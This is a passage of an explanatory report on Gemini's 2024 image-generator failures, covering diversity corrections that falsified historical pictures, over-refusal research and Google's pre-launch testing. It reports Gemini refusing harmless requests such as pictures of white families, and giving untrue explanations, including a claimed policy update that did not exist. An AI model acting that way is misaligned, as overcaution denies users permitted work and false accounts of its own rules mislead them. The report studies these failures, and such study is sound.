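Friedrich and colleagues also tried several corrections on Stable Diffusion 3.5. One pushed pictures towards a randomly chosen sex or race regardless of the prompt, much like the correction in the worked example, and it lowered precision. In another, the language model Llama 3 identified which groups fitted the prompt, and a program then added those groups to the text. This version had the highest precision and recall of all the corrections. It is the best evidence that a system can vary the sex and race of doctors without doing the same for popes. However, the test used only 60 prompts,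 and one AI model chose the fitting groups while another judged the pictures, so the two could share the same mistakes.

Other recent work suggests that the problem persists when a correction is applied regardless of the subject. *FairImagen* (2025) tested several methods on historical roles that only men had held. Most still produced mainly men, but two, including the paper's own, inaccurately added women. The same correction can also affect models differently. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (Raza, Powers and colleagues, 2025) tested fairness instructions on five models, including Google's Imagen 4. Some became more varied, some barely changed, and others overcorrected, producing unrealistically uniform results.

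Researchers are still developing ways to look up facts before rewriting a prompt. *KG-FairDiff* (2026) retrieves facts from a hand-made collection of about 1,200 on stereotypes and cultures, and a language model uses them to rewrite the prompt. Its tests cover 50 present-day professions but no historical requests, the kind Gemini got wrong.

### Which shares are right

The 60 per cent fitting share for doctors in the worked example is only an assumption, and the result depends on it. Moving the pictures from 95 per cent to 50 per cent reduces the error only if the fitting share is below 72.5 per cent, the midpoint between the two. If the fitting share is higher, the correction increases the error, even for an ordinary present-day request.

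One answer is to use actual shares, but that requires choosing a population. Luccioni and colleagues compared their pictures with the US workforce. OpenAI aimed its correction for DALL·E 2 at the world's population, and Krawczyk said Google's image features should reflect its users around the world. Baum and Villasenor argue that street scenes in Reykjavik and Tokyo should show the people who typically live in those cities. A crowd drawn from the world's population would match neither city. OpenAI conceded in its system card for DALL·E 3 that its more varied default might not match the make-up of any particular culture or region.

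Matching each group's actual share can also preserve an injustice. *Bias in Generative AI* (2024) compares pictures with US labour statistics but warns that those statistics may contain the bias that diversity efforts aim to reduce. If employers kept women out of a profession, a model that matches the workforce will keep drawing mostly men. This is a good reason to depart from the statistics when a picture is meant to suggest who could do a job, but not when it is meant to show who did the job in the past.

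Giving each racial category an equal share of the pictures avoids having to choose a population to match, and avoids carrying over past discrimination. The *Text-to-Image Representativity Fairness Evaluation Framework* takes this approach and gives each of six racial categories a sixth of the pictures. But the result depends on the choice of categories. With four categories (Asian, Black, Hispanic and white), a quarter of the people pictured would be Asian. FairFace has seven categories and counts East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian people separately, so those three groups would together make up 43 per cent.

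A third answer is to let users decide. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, built a system that lets users choose equal shares of each group, the shares in a given country or the world, or any other mix. If the user chooses country or world shares, a language model supplies the proportions with sources and a confidence score, and the system writes prompts to match. In their example, the proportions for doctors are 55.2 per cent white, 19.7 per cent Asian, 5.8 per cent Black and the rest other groups. In tests on 36 prompts, the skin tones in the pictures moved toward the stated target.

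Nizam and Davis decline to say which target is correct, and they accept that a user could choose a biased one. The advantage of their system is that the choice is explicit, so anyone can check the pictures against it. But most people who ask for a picture of a doctor will never state a target, so the developer still has to set a default. Nizam and Davis had to set one too, and they used global statistics where they exist and equal shares of skin tones where they don't.

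One could try to avoid the dispute by separating requests that call for facts from those that call for variety. *Fact-or-Fair* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) does this and proves that the two goals conflict within a single set of questions. If each question has one right answer among k groups, a model that always gives it scores zero for variety, and a model that spreads its answers evenly is right only one time in k. With four groups, a model that is right 90 per cent of the time can score at most about 0.31 out of 1 for variety. This limit does not apply across different sets of questions, so it does not prevent a system from being accurate about soldiers and varied about doctors. Gemini's false history was therefore not an unavoidable result of its variety.

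Sorting requests only determines when a system should add variety, though, not how much. Neither DoFaiR nor DivBench establishes the right amount. DivBench gives full marks for recall on an open prompt once every category has appeared, whether a group makes up 2 per cent of the pictures or 50. DoFaiR records which groups were present at an event and which was dominant, but not their shares.

For much of history, there are no figures for the demographic make-up of a society. *Synthetic History* (2025) set out to compare generated pictures with the actual demographics of past societies, but concluded that it could not establish a reliable factual baseline across so many periods and cultures, and used a language model's estimates instead. The demographics of medieval English kings are easy to establish because the list of kings is short and well known. But the archaeological evidence of Black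 people in Viking-era Britain gives no proportion, so any system that draws a crowd in a port there has to choose one.

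## Why harmless requests were refused

Gemini's second failure was refusing some ordinary requests, most notoriously requests for pictures of white people. Researchers call this over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one.

### The documented refusals

The best-known evidence comes from requests that differ in only one word. Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* reports that the prompt "Generate a glamour shot of a [ethnicity or nationality] couple" worked for Chinese, Jewish and South African couples but not for a white one. Fox Business' *Google apologizes after new Gemini AI refuses to show pictures* describes users' screenshots in which Gemini drew a Black family but not a white one, and Black and Hispanic women as scientists but no "white", "Caucasian" or "European" scientist.

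Gemini refused the request for a white family with the message that it could not generate images that specify ethnicity or race. That cannot have been the rule, since it generated an image of the Black family. Gemini's explanations could have had no basis in fact, so they are poor evidence of what caused the refusals.

Chance can also produce a striking set of screenshots. If Gemini had randomly refused half of all requests that named an ethnicity, one in 16 users who made all four requests would still have seen it draw the other three couples and refuse the white one. Those users would have been the most likely to post their results. Repeated tests by newsrooms are therefore more informative than individual screenshots.

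Those tests are stronger evidence of the refusals than of the difference between groups. Fox News Digital asked for a white person several times, and Gemini refused each time. It also refused to show a Black person, but offered images celebrating Black achievement instead. It supplied similar images for Native Americans and Asians but declined to do so for white people. The images of Black achievement showed Maya Angelou, Barack Obama and other real people. Google's filters were supposed to block generated pictures of named people, so these were probably existing photographs. This part of the test is therefore weak evidence about Imagen 2.

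The Daily Dot's *Why Google’s new AI Gemini accused of refusing to acknowledge the existence* (2024) also reports that Gemini refused requests for a white person and for a Black person when given no further detail. Popular Science's *Google pauses Gemini image tools after AI generates ‘inaccuracies’ in race* could not replicate users' findings and describes experiences that varied widely. By contrast, Platformer relays a report from the technology newsletter Stratechery that Gemini seemed to refuse every request for a picture of white men. Requests that included the word "white" were not always refused, though. CNN asked for a white farmer and got farmers of several ethnicities. Gemini probably treated requests for white people worse than matching requests for other groups, but not consistently.

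Gemini also refused some historical requests. Robertson got a picture of Vikings though another Verge reporter could not, and on a desktop computer Gemini would not show her "an American president from the 1800s". It was similarly cautious with requests for text. It would not recommend eating more meat or give the slogan of Yemen's Houthi movement, which Google's search engine readily supplied. It still refused the meat request on 27 February, five days after Google had stopped it from generating pictures of people.

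### What "over time" could mean

Raghavan wrote that the model had become too cautious "over time". He could have meant the months of development, when Google may have added one precaution after another, or the three weeks between the launch and the pause.

There is some evidence that Gemini's refusals changed after the launch. The New York Sun's *‘It’s Missing the Mark Here’* reports that on Wednesday 21 February Gemini refused to generate some images that it had generated earlier that week. Gemini replied to the paper that a recent policy update disallowed images of people entirely. CNN and The Verge both got pictures of people that day, so this was untrue. Google may still have tightened the system as complaints spread, or Gemini's answers to the same requests may simply have varied.

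The refusals were probably not all a reaction to the outcry. The Daily Dot published its results on Wednesday morning, before Google's first public statement that afternoon, though Google could have acted before it spoke. Das, whose post had helped start the controversy, warned that results would vary and guessed that Google was "probably trying experiments all the time". Different versions for different users would also help explain why the newsrooms got different results.

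Google has not disclosed what caused the refusals. It could have made Gemini more cautious by training the language model on more examples of refusals, putting stricter wording in the hidden instruction, adding a filter, or lowering the score at which an existing filter blocks a request. Refusals might also have become more common without any change to the system, because users began typing the requests most likely to fail once the first screenshots spread. However, that explanation does not fit Raghavan's statement that the model itself changed.

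A filter that blocks a request typically triggers a fixed message, whereas Gemini responded with varied lectures about stereotypes. This is weak evidence that the language model itself declined some requests, because of its training or its instructions. Tom's Guide also attributed the problem to the chatbot, but different refusals may have had different causes.

### How refusals spread to harmless requests

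Developers teach a language model to refuse by training it on harmful requests paired with refusals. Most of the words in a harmful request are harmless, and nothing in the training marks which ones made it harmful. The model can therefore learn to refuse requests that share only the harmless words.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. They used GPT-4o to remove the harm from the harmful requests in a training set while keeping everything else. For example, a request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one for steps to open the cabinet and retrieve them legally. They then trained a small version of Llama 3, Meta's openly available language model, on the original requests and refusals. This version was "uncensored", meaning it rarely refused anything before this training.

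The model refused 3.6 per cent of the cleaned-up requests before the training and all of them after training on refusals alone. Developers normally add ordinary requests paired with helpful answers to prevent this, but the model still refused 71 per cent when each ordinary example counted four times as much as each refusal. It refused 45 per cent even after GPT-4o had loosely reworded the cleaned-up requests and dropped several of their details.

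Training on harmless requests that closely resembled the harmful ones did help. Xue and colleagues replaced about 22,000 general examples with 248 made from the cleaned-up requests. Refusals of school mathematics problems fell from 96 per cent to 1 per cent. On OR-Bench's hard set of harmless prompts that look toxic, refusals fell from almost 100 per cent to 59 per cent. The model also became somewhat less safe, complying with 8 per cent of the harmful requests in one test, up from 1 per cent.

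These figures probably overstate the effect in a commercial product, because the models were small, the training was narrow, and the researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". Such searches can overcount refusals. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a refusal rate for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini of 32.8 per cent based on a search for opening phrases, but 20.9 per cent based on a judgement of the full answers, because the model often opened with a refusal and then answered anyway.

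The same mechanism could explain why Gemini refused to depict white couples in particular. If Google trained it to refuse racist requests, the phrase "white people" may have been common in the training examples and "Chinese couple" rare. This is conjecture, since Google has not published the examples. An instruction to avoid racial stereotypes might have had a similar effect.

Instructions alone can greatly change how often a model refuses requests. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that superficially resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), and 200 harmful questions for contrast. Llama 2, an earlier Meta model, fully refused 38 per cent of the harmless questions with its original system prompt and 14 per cent without it. For a small model from the French company Mistral, the rate rose from 0.8 to 9.6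 per cent when the researchers added an instruction to be safe. The weights stayed the same in both comparisons.

Röttger and colleagues attribute the refusals to oversensitivity to particular words. Llama 2 with its system prompt fully refused 24 of 25 questions that put a violent word in a safe setting, usually a game or a sport. It often identified the setting correctly and still refused. *RefusalBench* (2026) found an even larger effect from the text around a request. One change in framing raised the refusals of Amazon's Nova Pro from 0.6 to 86.7 per cent on the same biology prompts. A few new lines in Gemini's hidden instruction could therefore have been enough to make it "way more cautious".

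### Why an accurate filter stops mostly harmless requests

An image generator can also use separate filters to check the user's request, the rewritten prompt and the finished image. If harmful requests are rare, most of the requests that even a good filter stops will be harmless. In a made-up example where 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful, a filter that catches 95 per cent of those and wrongly stops 2 per cent of the rest would stop 95 harmful requests and 1,998 harmless ones.

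| Type of request | Total | Stopped | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Harmless | 99,900 | 1,998 | 97,902 |

The filter refuses about 21 harmless requests for each harmful one. In general, if h is the share of requests that are harmful, c the share of those that the filter catches, and w the share of harmless requests that it wrongly stops, then

harmless refusals per harmful refusal = w × (1 − h) ÷ (c × h)

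This ratio gets worse as harmful requests become rarer. The same filter would look excellent on a test with 1,000 requests of each kind, where it would stop 950 harmful requests and only 20 harmless ones.

Adding filters makes the ratio worse. If three filters each have these error rates and make their mistakes independently, a harmless request has a 0.98³, or about 94 per cent, chance of getting through all three, so together they stop about 5,900 harmless requests. The second and third filters catch the last five harmful requests but also stop about 3,900 more harmless ones. Real filters tend to make some of the same mistakes, so they would stop fewer harmless requests than this.

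Platformer attributed Gemini's refusals to prompt rewriting but did not explain the connection. The added ethnic terms may have made the next filter more likely to flag the prompt as sensitive. This would not account for the difference between groups, because the same thing should have happened to requests for a Chinese couple.

Outside observers have difficulty telling which part of a system refused a request. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* distinguishes between the parts for written requests. On OR-Bench's hard set, a separate classifier blocked 17.4 per cent of the prompts to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2 per cent. The classifier therefore accounted for nearly three quarters of the refusals that appeared to be excessive caution by the model.

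### Measuring over-refusal in image models

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *OVERT*, built the first large test of over-refusal for text-to-image models, and cite Gemini's refusals as an example of the problem. They used a language model to write 4,600 harmless prompts in nine sensitive categories, such as violence, privacy and discrimination, and to turn some of them into 1,785 harmful counterparts. They kept harmless prompts that another model, Chameleon, often refused. The test is therefore deliberately hard, and its refusal rates do not show how often ordinary users meet a refusal. These are the average results, with a sample of the harmless prompts:

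| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% |
| DALL·E 3, through OpenAI's interface for developers | 18.5% | 57.2% |
| DALL·E 3, on the ChatGPT website | 51.7% | 76.3% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 3.0% |

Systems that handled harmful prompts more safely also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898 (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). The trade-off is not fixed, however. The developer version of DALL·E 3 was better than Imagen 3 at telling the two kinds of prompt apart, refusing fewer harmless prompts and more harmful ones.

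The two versions of DALL·E 3 are the most useful comparison for Gemini. They use the same image model, but the website refused nearly three times as many harmless prompts as the other version. Cheng and colleagues suspect its filters are stricter. An image model's refusal rate in one product does not reliably predict its rate in another.

On prompts about discrimination, the category closest to Gemini's failure, Imagen 3 refused 13 per cent of the harmless prompts and only 23 per cent of the harmful ones. The website version of DALL·E 3 did worse on prompts about illegal activities, refusing 74 per cent of the harmless ones and 67 per cent of the harmful ones. In one pair of prompts, a request for a video-game scene about planning heroin routes was refused, but a request for a realistic picture of smugglers doing the same thing was not.

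Cheng and colleagues also tried rewriting the prompts to avoid refusals. For harmless prompts related to illegal activities, this cut Imagen 3's refusal rate from 48 per cent to 2 per cent, but much of the improvement came from changing what the prompts asked for, as only 44 per cent of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning.

Image models still refused harmless requests in 2026. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested scenes that tend to evoke stereotypes, using prompts that left out the stereotyped attribute, such as "A person sprinting on a track field". Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21.2 per cent of these requests, mostly ones drawn from stereotypes about race, religion and profession. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 returned no picture for only 0.3 per cent. Technical errors may explain some of the missing pictures, but such errors should not cluster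 around race and religion. GPT Image 2 also refused a harmless request in *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), a test of AI tools for designing interactive stories, when it would not draw a map for a story about escaping from a mental hospital. Some of the tested models' refusals disappeared on a second attempt.

Language models now do well on the older tests. The models in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* refused 0.4 to 2.8 per cent of the prompts in XSTest, but 15 to 45 per cent of those in FalseReject, a newer and harder set. Refusal rates also vary widely by subject. In *HealMed* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash refused none of 3,600 medical questions and GPT-4o refused 0.44 per cent. In *RefusalBench*, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7 per cent of attempts at harmless biology-research prompts, though there were only 12 such prompts, each tried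 five times. Mistral Large 3 refused 0.6 per cent of the whole set, which included the riskier prompts.

Extra caution also mainly affects borderline requests. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) reports that attaching a blank image to a written request made models refuse more of the harmless prompts that looked toxic, but no more of the neutral ones. If Gemini became more cautious in the same way, it would have refused to draw a white family but still drawn landscapes as usual.

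### Opposite errors with a common fault

Over-refusal withholds a picture, while inserted diversity adds details the user did not want. Fixing one problem can make the other more common. Google could have responded to the false historical pictures by blocking more historical subjects, but it would then have refused more harmless requests. Relaxing the refusals without changing the prompt rewriting would have let more false pictures through.

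Yet both errors come from reacting to one feature of a request and ignoring the rest. Because of the diversity measure, Gemini varied the people in its images whether the request was for a modern office or the German army of 1943. It also treated the word "white" as a warning sign, even in a request for a family portrait. The user who misspelt "soldier" got one error with the correct spelling and the other after adding a letter.

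Engadget ran into both errors in one test. It asked Gemini for pictures of popes throughout the ages and got people of colour. When it asked Gemini to make the pictures historically accurate, Gemini refused.

Naming a race in a prompt should keep an image generator from varying it, but racial terms also seemed to trigger many of the refusals. A user who wanted a picture of a white couple therefore risked a refusal by including the word "white" and risked getting couples of various races by omitting it.

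## Why review before launch did not stop it

Google does not appear to have published who tested Gemini's image generator before launch, which prompts they tried or what they saw. The public record consists of short remarks by executives, accounts from mostly anonymous employees, and outside criticism. It leaves three explanations open: testers may never have tried historical prompts, they may have seen the inaccurate images without stopping the launch, or the images may have been close to what some of Google's staff wanted.

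### What Google has said about its testing

The dangers Google listed, both at launch and in Raghavan's post, were mainly violent or sexually explicit pictures and pictures of real people. Google would not want such pictures in any context. But a picture of a Native American woman as a senator is fine for a present-day scene and false for the 1800s. A reviewer who checked pictures against Google's list would have let it through. Neither the launch announcement nor Raghavan's post describes a check for historical accuracy.

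Pichai's memo to staff on 27 February was more open about the process. Michigan Public's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* quotes his promise of "structural changes, updated product guidelines, improved launch processes, robust evals and red-teaming". Evals, or evaluations, are sets of test prompts with a way of scoring the results, and red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. The promise implies that the existing process had fallen short, but Pichai did not say whether testers had missed the fault or managers had let it pass. Solana complained, correctly, that the memo did not describe in any detail what had gone wrong.

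Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who had returned to work on AI, told an audience in San Francisco that "We definitely messed up on the image generation", and he thought "it was mostly due to not thorough testing", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’ to work on AI*. The Guardian's *‘We Definitely Messed Up’* (2024) dates the remark to a hackathon on 2 March and reports that outside experts also thought Google had not tested Gemini thoroughly.

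Brin's words suggest that Google did some testing, but he did not say what it covered. Ben's Bites' *Google's Co-founder answers questions about Gemini and AGI* quotes his excuse that anyone who red-teams an AI model will "get weird corner cases", meaning failures that appear only in unusual circumstances. A misspelt request for a German soldier could fairly be called a corner case, but "an image of a pope" is about as simple as an image request can be.

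### How a large test can miss the fault

If Brin is right, the testers either tried too few prompts or tried the wrong ones. Historical prompts seem to have failed so often that a handful should have been enough. Let f be the share of historical prompts that produce a false picture, and suppose that each prompt fails or passes independently of the others. The chance that n of them all pass is then

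chance of seeing no failure = (1 − f)ⁿ

If half of historical prompts fail, a test of ten such prompts has a 1 in 1,024 chance of missing the problem. But a test of a million prompts will miss it if none of them are historical.

Testers could also draw prompts at random from the requests users are likely to make. This table shows how many prompts they would need for a 95 per cent chance of at least one failure on a historical request. The last column uses a made-up figure of one historical request in 100.

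| Share of historical prompts that fail | Historical prompts needed | Randomly drawn prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 598 |
| 10% | 29 | 2,995 |
| 1% | 299 | 29,956 |

Five well-chosen prompts are therefore about as likely to reveal the failure as 600 random ones. A random sample has the advantage that nobody has to think of history in advance, but it only helps if somebody looks at the individual pictures. In a sample of 1,000 prompts, about ten would be historical and five of those would fail. A report that gave only the overall pass rate, 99.5 per cent, would hide the failure of half the historical prompts, much as the average error hid a bad result in the earlier example.

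The calculation also assumes that the historical prompts differ from each other. Ten requests for the Founding Fathers are closer to one test than to ten. A tester who tried only that subject and, like Robertson, got mostly white men would have concluded that Gemini handled history well.

Google's later tests of Imagen 2 produced 14,000 pictures, but only of people in various professions, so they could not have exposed problems with pictures of popes or medieval kings. The tests also bypassed Gemini's prompt rewriting, so even a long list of historical prompts would probably have exposed little. Google may have run other tests on the complete app before launch, but it has not described them.

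### Tests that look for too little diversity

A test can include historical prompts and still miss the fault if it measures only a lack of variety. Suppose testers want at least 40 per cent of the people in the pictures to come from outside the largest group, and they record how far each prompt falls short:

shortfall = 40% − share outside the largest group, or 0 if that share is 40% or more

In the earlier example, 5 per cent of the doctors and 1 per cent of the German soldiers came from outside the largest group before the correction. Afterwards, the figure was 50 per cent for both.

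| Request | Shortfall before correction | Shortfall after correction | Recorded improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor today | 35 points | 0 | 35 points |
| A German soldier in 1943 | 39 points | 0 | 39 points |

The test records a bigger improvement for the soldiers than for the doctors, although the correction made the pictures of soldiers false. Moving the 40 per cent line does not help, because a shortfall cannot go below zero, so any result above the line gets a perfect score. To detect too much variety, the testers would also have to set a different upper limit for each prompt, and somebody would have to know who served in the German army or sat in the Senate.

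There is some evidence that Google was worried about its models producing racial stereotypes. Android Authority's *Here's the controversial origin story of Gemini, complete with lots of racism* (2025) summarises a WIRED article about how Google built its chatbots. Early prototypes of Bard produced "comically bad" racial stereotypes, and so did early prototypes of Gemini's image generator. People who had seen these results would naturally check whether the stereotypes had gone, and a diverse set of pictures would have looked like success. This makes it easy to understand why they might have tested only for stereotypes, though it does not show that they did. It also means that Google was not simply careless about how its image generator depicted race.

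### Mitchell's argument about foreseeable uses

A test set includes historical prompts only if somebody thinks of them, and Margaret Mitchell argued in Time that somebody at Google should have thought of them. She had founded and co-led Google's Ethical AI team, and Google had dismissed her and her co-lead after they wrote a report warning of similar problems with language models. Her essay partly defends her field against critics who had blamed "AI ethics" for the pictures, arguing that Google had failed to apply it properly.

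Her method starts before a company builds anything. The developers ask how people will use the system and how to make it as beneficial as possible in each case. They have to consider misuse and malicious use as well as intended uses.

Mitchell had made a chart for this some years earlier. It covers intended and unintended uses and users, and developers fill each cell with examples. The top row lists cases where AI is most likely to be beneficial, and the middle row lists those where it is most likely to do harm, although some unforeseen uses there may be good. She expects mixed results in the remaining cells. She filled in some examples for Gemini in her essay.

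After completing the chart, the developers work out which errors are likely in each context and whether they would mainly affect people who already face discrimination. For Gemini, this could have led to a component to determine whether a user wanted a historical picture or a varied one, and whether the request was ambiguous or malicious. Mitchell counts historical pictures among the foreseeable uses. She thinks Gemini instead had a "one size fits all" approach, which made some of its pictures refreshing and others embarrassing.

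Mitchell credits Google's developers with foreseeing that the system might show too many white people in neutral or positive roles, and she thinks they probably added a component to produce darker skin tones. She suspects they dealt with this risk because such a bias was "an easily foreseeable PR nightmare" for a company whose photo app had labelled Black people as gorillas in 2015. She suspects they missed the trouble over the context of a request because it was harder to imagine.

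Finally, Mitchell argues that foreseeing how people will use a system takes skills from social science, cognitive science and human-computer interaction. Companies tend to give people with these skills less influence than engineers, and she writes that "my guess is that this was true in the case of Gemini". On this view, the people best able to foresee the problem lacked the influence to prevent it.

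Her claim that historical pictures were a foreseeable use is convincing. Popes and kings are among the most common subjects in the history of art, and users were asking for them within three weeks of the launch. Google could also have learned from OpenAI's published account of overdoing the same technique. But the chart would not have guaranteed that Google caught the problem, because developers who were thinking only of doctors and teachers could have filled every cell with those examples.

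Mitchell's claim about influence is weaker. She no longer worked at Google, she says she is guessing, and she concludes that companies should give more power to people with her skills. Her claim is also hard to reconcile with Solana's reporting. His sources said that Google's Responsible AI team had championed the system that rewrote prompts. If they are right, at least one team concerned with ethics had plenty of influence. It may have used that influence to address the bias everybody already knew about, which would fit Mitchell's description of the error but not her explanation of why it happened.

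### Whether anyone gave a warning

The main evidence that people at Google saw the problem in advance comes from the same article. Unnamed people close to the project said the Gemini team received a warning about "overdiversification" before launch. They also said the team understood how much the diversity measures lowered the quality of Gemini's results, even for harmless requests.

This would be important if confirmed, but no other published account seems to support it, and Solana is a hostile critic. The scope of the warning is also unclear. Solana's own sarcastic definition of "overdiversification" is "erasing white people from human history", but an engineer could use the word when a request for one mechanic returned a list of mechanics of different ethnicities. A tester might have complained about that without ever seeing an image of a Black pope.

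Solana's sources also describe a company in which such a warning could easily get lost. Thousands of people worked on separate parts of the product and rarely worked together. When colleagues from other teams tried to help with Gemini, their efforts were "either lost or ignored". None of the people he interviewed could name one person responsible for the failure.

Fox Business' *Former Google employee* describes the reviews in more detail, again from one anonymous source. Google checked new products against its published AI principles. Staff submitted cases through an online form. The form had no deadlines unless a team said it was about to launch, and no alerts if the assigned reviewer was away. Some reviewers had no technical background. Reviewers could ask a product team to run tests, but the team could refuse because the two groups answered to different managers.

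The source also alleges that reviewers had judged the chatbot unsafe to release, and that the head of the review team edited their findings before passing them to senior managers. She defended her decision by saying the product was only a preview. Google told Fox that these were "old claims" from a single former employee and did not accurately describe how it launches AI products.

Most of this evidence concerns the chatbot's original release as Bard, before it could generate images. At best, it shows how Google handled unwelcome findings in general. It doesn't show what anyone found in February 2024, and the process may have changed by then.

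The best chance of an official answer came in June 2024, when the Republican senators Cynthia Lummis, Mike Lee and J.D. Vance sent Pichai a letter (Office of Senator Lummis, 2024). They asked whether Google had known about the problems before release. If it had, they wanted to know why it felt comfortable releasing the product, and if it had not, why it had failed to find the problems. They asked for separate answers about the image model and the text model. These were the right questions, although the letter overstated the fault by saying that users had found Gemini tuned to make "only" diverse pictures of people. No reply from Google appears to be public.

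### The pressure to launch

Many accounts blame competition for the failure. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google reportedly declared a "code red" in response. The anonymous source in Fox Business said some employees wanted to examine the data behind Bard because early results worried them, but managers refused because "we are losing to ChatGPT". Managers also changed the risk assessment to focus on a model's effects on the business instead of its effects on users. Promotion depended more on launching new products than on improving old ones, so few people had a reason to delay.

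Competitive pressure probably also affected the image feature, since OpenAI had built DALL·E 3 into ChatGPT the previous autumn. But haste does not explain why testers would skip historical prompts, because trying five of them takes only a few minutes. It would better explain why someone ignored a warning, since fixing the fault would have meant changing how Gemini rewrote prompts and then testing everything again. So if competition was the main cause, it is somewhat more likely that somebody at Google knew about the fault before launch.

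The anonymous accounts are also in tension. The source in Fox Business said Google had stopped caring about fairness and bias in its rush to launch. One of Solana's sources said his colleagues spent "probably half of our engineering hours" on diversity. The two may have been describing different years and teams. Both may also have exaggerated, since each was speaking to an outlet critical of Google. Neither account can easily support a general claim about the company's priorities.

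### Whether anyone wanted the result

Google wanted Gemini's pictures to show a variety of people, and said so. It is unclear whether anyone there wanted this in historical pictures too, or at least did not mind it.

Some critics argued that the result was too easy to predict to be an accident. If a developer tells a system to add several ethnicities to every picture of people, without specifying when this makes sense, the system will add them to pictures of the German army. Michigan Public points out that even engineers cannot always predict what their AI tools will produce. But someone with no knowledge of how a language model works could have predicted this result by reading the instruction and thinking of a historical example.

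The argument shows that Google could have foreseen the pictures, but not that it did. People often miss an obvious conclusion because nobody has asked the question, and a team worried about a lack of diversity had little reason to ask this one. The argument also depends on the instruction being unconditional. If Google had told Gemini to add variety only when a prompt left the people unspecified, the developers could have believed they had dealt with the problem. The refusals are even harder to predict from an instruction about variety, so the argument is weak evidence that Google intended them.

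Former employees have blamed Google's culture. In *Google’s Woke AI Wasn’t a Mistake. We Know. We Were There* (Block and Reingold, 2024), an article in the online publication The Free Press, they describe a company that put diversity, equity and inclusion ahead of good products. Some said managers discouraged them from hiring white men and engineers had to state the "DEI impact" of even tiny software fixes. Shaun Maguire, a former partner at Google's investment arm, said he was "not shocked at all" by the pictures, which he called a symptom of a larger cultural problem. A former AI researcher at Google Brain, one of the company's research groups, said a model is "just a reflection of the people who trained it".

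These people mostly describe hiring and promotion, which are only loosely related to how Gemini rewrote prompts. Maguire left in 2019 and David Kiferbaum, a business manager who described pressure to recruit minorities, left in 2023, both before Google added image generation to Gemini. Google Ventures called Maguire's claims "baseless and factually inaccurate". The anonymous researcher worked in a more relevant field, but made only a general remark about how people's decisions shape models. That remark is consistent with the failure being either an oversight or deliberate.

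The culture they describe could still matter indirectly. If staff were afraid to question a diversity measure, as many of Solana's sources said, a tester who saw a strange picture might have kept quiet. Managers may also have thought too much variety was safer than too little, because they expected too little to bring worse publicity. In either case, Google would have tolerated the pictures without anyone intending to make them.

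Solana also reports that, according to several sources, the team later decided the real problem was the pictures of Black and Asian Nazis, which were offensive to people of colour, and not the absence of white people elsewhere. He presents this as proof that the team had learned nothing. But if this is true, it is awkward for his own argument, because the team did not want the pictures of Nazi soldiers, which are the best documented of the false pictures. It might have minded the pictures of popes and founding fathers much less.

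Block and Reingold also quote Brin as saying that Google had not fully understood why Gemini "leans left in many cases" and had not intended this. He had an obvious reason to say so, but no document or named witness has shown that anyone at Google planned the historical pictures, although many unhappy employees were willing to talk to reporters.

Incomplete testing is the most likely explanation for the historical pictures. It requires only that testers looking for one kind of bias did not look for its opposite, and Brin's remark supports it directly. It is also quite possible that Google ignored a warning, since one tester may have seen what most of the others missed. A deliberate attempt to rewrite history is the least likely explanation, because Google withdrew the pictures within two days of the first widespread complaints.

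## How Google restored pictures of people and how its models behave now

Google expected to restore pictures of people within a few weeks. It took six months, and about a year for free users. Google then switched to a design in which a Gemini model generates the pictures itself. Tests of Google's image models in 2026 have mostly shown too little variety, the bias that Google's diversity measure was meant to correct.

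### The return of the feature

On 26 February 2024, at a trade fair in Barcelona, Demis Hassabis gave the first estimate of when Gemini would generate pictures of people again. Quartz quotes him calling the emphasis on diversity "a well-intended feature" that Google had applied "too bluntly". He hoped to restore pictures of people in "the next couple of weeks, few weeks". Reuters' *Google aims to relaunch Gemini AI image tool in a few weeks* (2024) reported the same estimate.

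Google could have edited and retested an instruction in a few weeks. The longer delay suggests that Google changed more than a few lines of text, or that it did not trust a quick fix after so much bad publicity.

Google announced the return of pictures of people on 28 August, in a post by Dave Citron, a senior director of product on Gemini, according to NBC Los Angeles. The post, Google's *New in Gemini*, described an "early access version" for subscribers to Gemini Advanced, Business and Enterprise, starting in English. The pictures came from a new image model, Imagen 3. TechCentral.ie's *Google updates AI image generation tools after 'inaccuracy' incident* (2024) reported the next day that only paying subscribers would get the feature.

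Google still excluded photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, any depiction of minors, and excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes. Under the new rules, the ban on depicting minors covered many innocent pictures, including family portraits with children. It applied whatever the family's race, whereas in February users had complained that Gemini would draw a Black family but not a white one.

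On 9 October, 9to5Google (2024) reported that Imagen 3 was available to all Gemini users, but that free accounts still could not make pictures of people. (The article dates the start of paid access to May, which conflicts with Google's own August post.) 9to5Google later reported that Google extended the feature to Gmail, Docs and its other office software in early 2025, with 1 March as the target for the Gemini app. It also reported that free users began to get pictures of people at around the same time.

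### What Google disclosed about the repair

Citron's post mentions "technical improvements" along with "improved evaluation sets, red-teaming exercises and clear product principles", but does not explain any of them. Google may have removed the diversity instruction, rewritten it, or added a condition for historical subjects.

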